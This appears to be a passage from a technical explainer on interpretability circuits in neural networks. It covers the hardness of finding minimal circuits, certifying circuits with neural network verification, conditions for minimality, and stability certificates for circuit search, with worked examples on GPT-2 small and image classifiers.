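A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in few tests. The researcher puts the neurons in order and removes the first half. If the behaviour survives, they remove half of the remaining neurons. If it doesn't, they restore half of those they removed. They continue halving in this way until they find a point where the circuit works but removing the next neuron breaks it. For the 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small, this takes at most 16 tests, as long as the behaviour disappears when all of them are removed.

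The guarantee is correspondingly weak, since the search can return the entire network if the first neuron in the order is essential. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to guide the search towards smaller circuits. Attribution patching could supply the order, with the lowest-scoring neurons removed first, but it would not strengthen the guarantee.

### What hardness leaves open

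NP-hardness is a worst-case result. Any given quick method fails on some networks, and the difficulty increases steeply as those networks get larger. This doesn't show that GPT-2 small is one of these networks. The proofs use networks designed to encode difficult puzzles, whereas training may produce networks with structure that makes the search easier. For example, if the effects of neurons added up, ranking the neurons by effect would be enough.

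Practical methods also solve many NP-hard problems at useful sizes. Adolfi and colleagues show that several of the problems involving a finite list of inputs can be translated into logical satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist. They don't test this on trained networks.

They acknowledge that real networks may be easier, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often return circuits that conflict with each other or fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. That evidence seems weak, since the methods may fail because they use poor approximations rather than because the problem is hard on those networks. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know the smallest circuits in some trained networks and measure how much computation it takes to find them.

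The results apply in part to transformers, which contain multi-layer perceptrons, so a general method for finding a transformer's smallest neuron circuits would face the same difficulty. It is not known whether the problem is easier for trained transformers, or how hard it is to find a minimal sufficient circuit (one with no smaller working circuit inside it) when there is no limit on its size.

### Certifying a circuit over a range of inputs

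Checking a given circuit is a different problem from finding the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues check a given circuit with neural network verification, which proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a continuous range.

Testing a circuit on sample inputs can miss errors that a verifier can find. Suppose a model computes $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, and a proposed circuit keeps only the first term. The two agree at $x = 0.5$, 0.8 and 0.9, so a test on those inputs finds no error. But at $x = 1.5$ the model gives 2 and the circuit gives 1.5. If the allowed difference is 0.2, the circuit is valid for all inputs from 0 to 1.2 but not for all inputs from 0 to 1.5. A verifier can prove this by bounding the difference over each range.

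The procedure for certifying a circuit over inputs is as follows.

1. Choose a set of images, a range of small changes to their pixels, and a tolerance $\delta$ for the difference in output.
2. Copy the circuit and join the copy to the full network, so that both receive the same input. In the copy, fix everything outside the circuit to a constant, such as zero.
3. Use the verifier to determine whether any input in the range makes the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$.
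4. Start with the whole network as the circuit, and try removing each component in turn. Keep the removal only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still matches.

The only change needed to certify the replacement values is to give the full network and the copy separate inputs. The copy runs on a fixed image, while the full network runs on any image in the range and supplies the activations outside the circuit. The verifier then checks that none of these activations moves the copy's output too far from the model's normal output on the fixed image.

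The verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses bounds on activations and splits the range into smaller parts when those bounds are too loose to show whether a removal is safe. If it can't prove that a removal is safe, the search has to keep the component, even if removing it would do no harm, so the circuit can end up larger than necessary.

Hadad and colleagues ran this search on image networks from earlier verification research, including a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, for CIFAR-10. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. For comparison, they ran the same search with sampled inputs in step 3, and produced 100 circuits with each method. The table gives average times and circuit sizes, and the share of circuits found by sampling that met the tolerance over the whole range.

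| Dataset | Sampling: time | Sampling: size | Sampling: held | Verification: time | Verification: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

Between 54% and 91% of the circuits found by sampling failed. None of the certified circuits failed, and they were only slightly larger, but finding them took thousands of times as long. When the researchers varied the replacement values instead, 37% to 67% of the circuits found using zeros or averages failed. Finding certified ones took between 176 and 5,408 seconds on average.

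These are high failure rates, though they come from a search that checked only sampled inputs. Testing more inputs, or looking for ones that break the circuit, would probably catch many of the failures in much less time than verification, but it could not prove that none remained.

### When a certified circuit is also minimal

Proving that a circuit works doesn't prove that it is small. Trying to remove each component once reaches a quasi-minimal circuit along the way, and repeating such passes until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal one. Repetition can raise the number of tests from $N$ to about $N^2/2$.

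Hadad and colleagues show that a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. If the final circuit contained a smaller working circuit, it would have at least one component outside that smaller circuit. When the search tested removing that component, the remaining components would still have included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have passed the test. The search would then have removed the component, so it could not be in the final circuit.

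Monotonicity fails when components oppose each other. In one of their examples, two identical neurons contribute $+\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $-\text{ReLU}(x)$, and a third contributes $x$. The third alone is a working circuit, but adding only one of the other two breaks it. The IOI circuit has heads that work against the right answer, so a faithfulness test on it may not be monotonic either.

The proof of monotonicity for a test that certifies inputs and replacement values together requires a demanding condition. The replacement range must include the input range, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must be one that the network can produce. Even a chain of two neurons violates the second requirement if the second neuron always copies the first, because no input gives the two neurons different values.

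When the test is monotonic, they can also look for the circuit with the fewest components. They remove single components, then pairs, then groups of three, and record every group whose removal breaks the behaviour, which they call a blocking set. Any working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, a circuit needs $a$ and either $b$ or $c$, so it has at least two components. If the verifier then certifies $\{a, b\}$, no smaller circuit can exist.

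Finding the smallest set that meets every blocking set is itself NP-hard, but existing solvers can often find it. In the experiments, some circuits from the ordinary search matched this lower bound. Others were larger, so the smallest possible size remained unknown. Removing every group of up to three heads in GPT-2 small would take nearly 500,000 tests, which is far fewer than $2^{144}$ but still many if each test requires a proof.

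### Circuits that don't depend on a few prompts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify the search instead of the circuit's behaviour. They look for components that the search returns consistently, because the circuit it finds can change with the prompts.

1. Make 1,000 random samples of the dataset, deleting each example with probability $p$.
2. Run the same circuit search on each sample.
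3. Include a component if the search chose it in more than a proportion $\tau$ of the samples, and exclude it if the search rejected it that often. Otherwise make no decision and leave it out of the circuit. Allow for sampling error, so that the results hold with 99.9% confidence.

The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

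The formula follows from how often the edits affect a sample. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove every edited example, and the search runs on the same data as before. The edits can therefore change the proportion of samples that include a component by at most $1 - p^r$. If the proportion was above $\tau$, it stays above one-half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$.

With the image settings ($p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$), the guarantee covers a single edit. Raising $p$ to 0.99, which deletes 99% of the examples, would extend the guarantee to 59 edits, the largest number reported, but would leave only about ten examples in each sample from a dataset of 1,000.

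The published theorem states that each component's status stays the same after the edits, but this formula ensures only that the edits can't turn an included component into an excluded one, or the reverse. Suppose the search includes a head whenever at least one of six particular prompts survives. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, that happens in $1 - 0.6^6$, or 95.3%, of samples, so the head is in the circuit. Removing one of those prompts lowers this to 92.2%, which is still a large majority, but a new run would leave the head undecided.

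The method works with any circuit search, and Anani and colleagues applied it to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. On IOI, the most accurate certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% to match it. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. They chose the settings that worked best for each task, so the improvement might be smaller on a new task.

The 1,000 searches took about 2.4 times as long as one, because they shared the forward and backward passes. Attribution patching should save time in the same way, because once a researcher has stored each prompt's scores, averaging them over a different sample needs no further passes.

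A stable circuit may still be the wrong one. A search that always returned the first ten heads would pass a stability test on any dataset. If two redundant neurons both score zero on every prompt, the method excludes both with high confidence.

The results on images also show why stability and accuracy together don't establish faithfulness. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits in one image classifier were 94% accurate, while the full model was 7% accurate. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. They may be right, but a circuit that correctly classifies images the model gets wrong is not reproducing the model's behaviour.

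### Which question each method answers

Attribution patching comes with no proof about circuits. The available bounds on its estimates cover only the effects of single nodes, so even exact scores would not prove claims about circuits.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Roughly how much would patching this node alone change the metric on these prompts? |
| Taylor remainder bound | How far could that estimate be from the exact effect? |
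| Random-subset check | Could an unverified node have a large effect by itself? |
| Measured faithfulness | How well does this set reproduce the behaviour on the tested prompts? |
| Verification, from Hadad and colleagues | Does this set match the model for every input, or every replacement value, in a stated range? |
| Stability certificate, from Anani and colleagues | Would a few different prompts reverse the decision to include or exclude this component? |

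A positive answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A certified circuit can omit a node with a large exact effect, because the definition allows any set of nodes that reproduces the output. A node can also have an accurate score and a stable place in a circuit, even if that circuit fails on another prompt.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers have used attribution patching on language models with more than 100 billion parameters. Hadad and colleagues certified circuits of about 5 to 66 components in image classifiers. Verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but they still have serious difficulty with transformers.

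The main obstacle is that a verifier might not finish even one proof, rather than the number of proofs required. Attention multiplies activations by weights that also depend on the input, and uncertainty about both makes it difficult to keep the bounds tight through many layers. If each proof took 10 seconds, one pass over the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take under four days, but a pass over the 2.7 billion neuron nodes of Chinchilla on a long prompt would take about 850 years.

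The meaning of a continuous range of inputs is also less clear for text than for images. Changing an image's pixels slightly gives another realistic image, but a slightly changed token embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token. A certificate for all nearby embeddings would cover many inputs that can never occur, and might not cover the same sentence with a different name.

For a short, fixed list of prompts, a researcher can get a guarantee without a verifier by testing every case. For example, testing a circuit on the 120 IOI prompts made from six names, with the activations outside the circuit taken from each of the 120 prompts in turn, requires 14,400 runs. This takes about 14 seconds at 1,000 runs a second. If every run is within the tolerance, the circuit is faithful over that whole domain. Repeating the test with each of the published circuit's 26 heads removed in turn would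 take another six minutes and show whether the circuit is locally minimal.

Proving stronger claims soon becomes impractical even here. Testing every subset of the 26 heads in the same way would take about 31 years. If each of the 118 heads outside the circuit could take its activation from a different prompt, there would be $120^{118}$ combinations to test for every base prompt. None of these tests would cover prompts with a seventh name.
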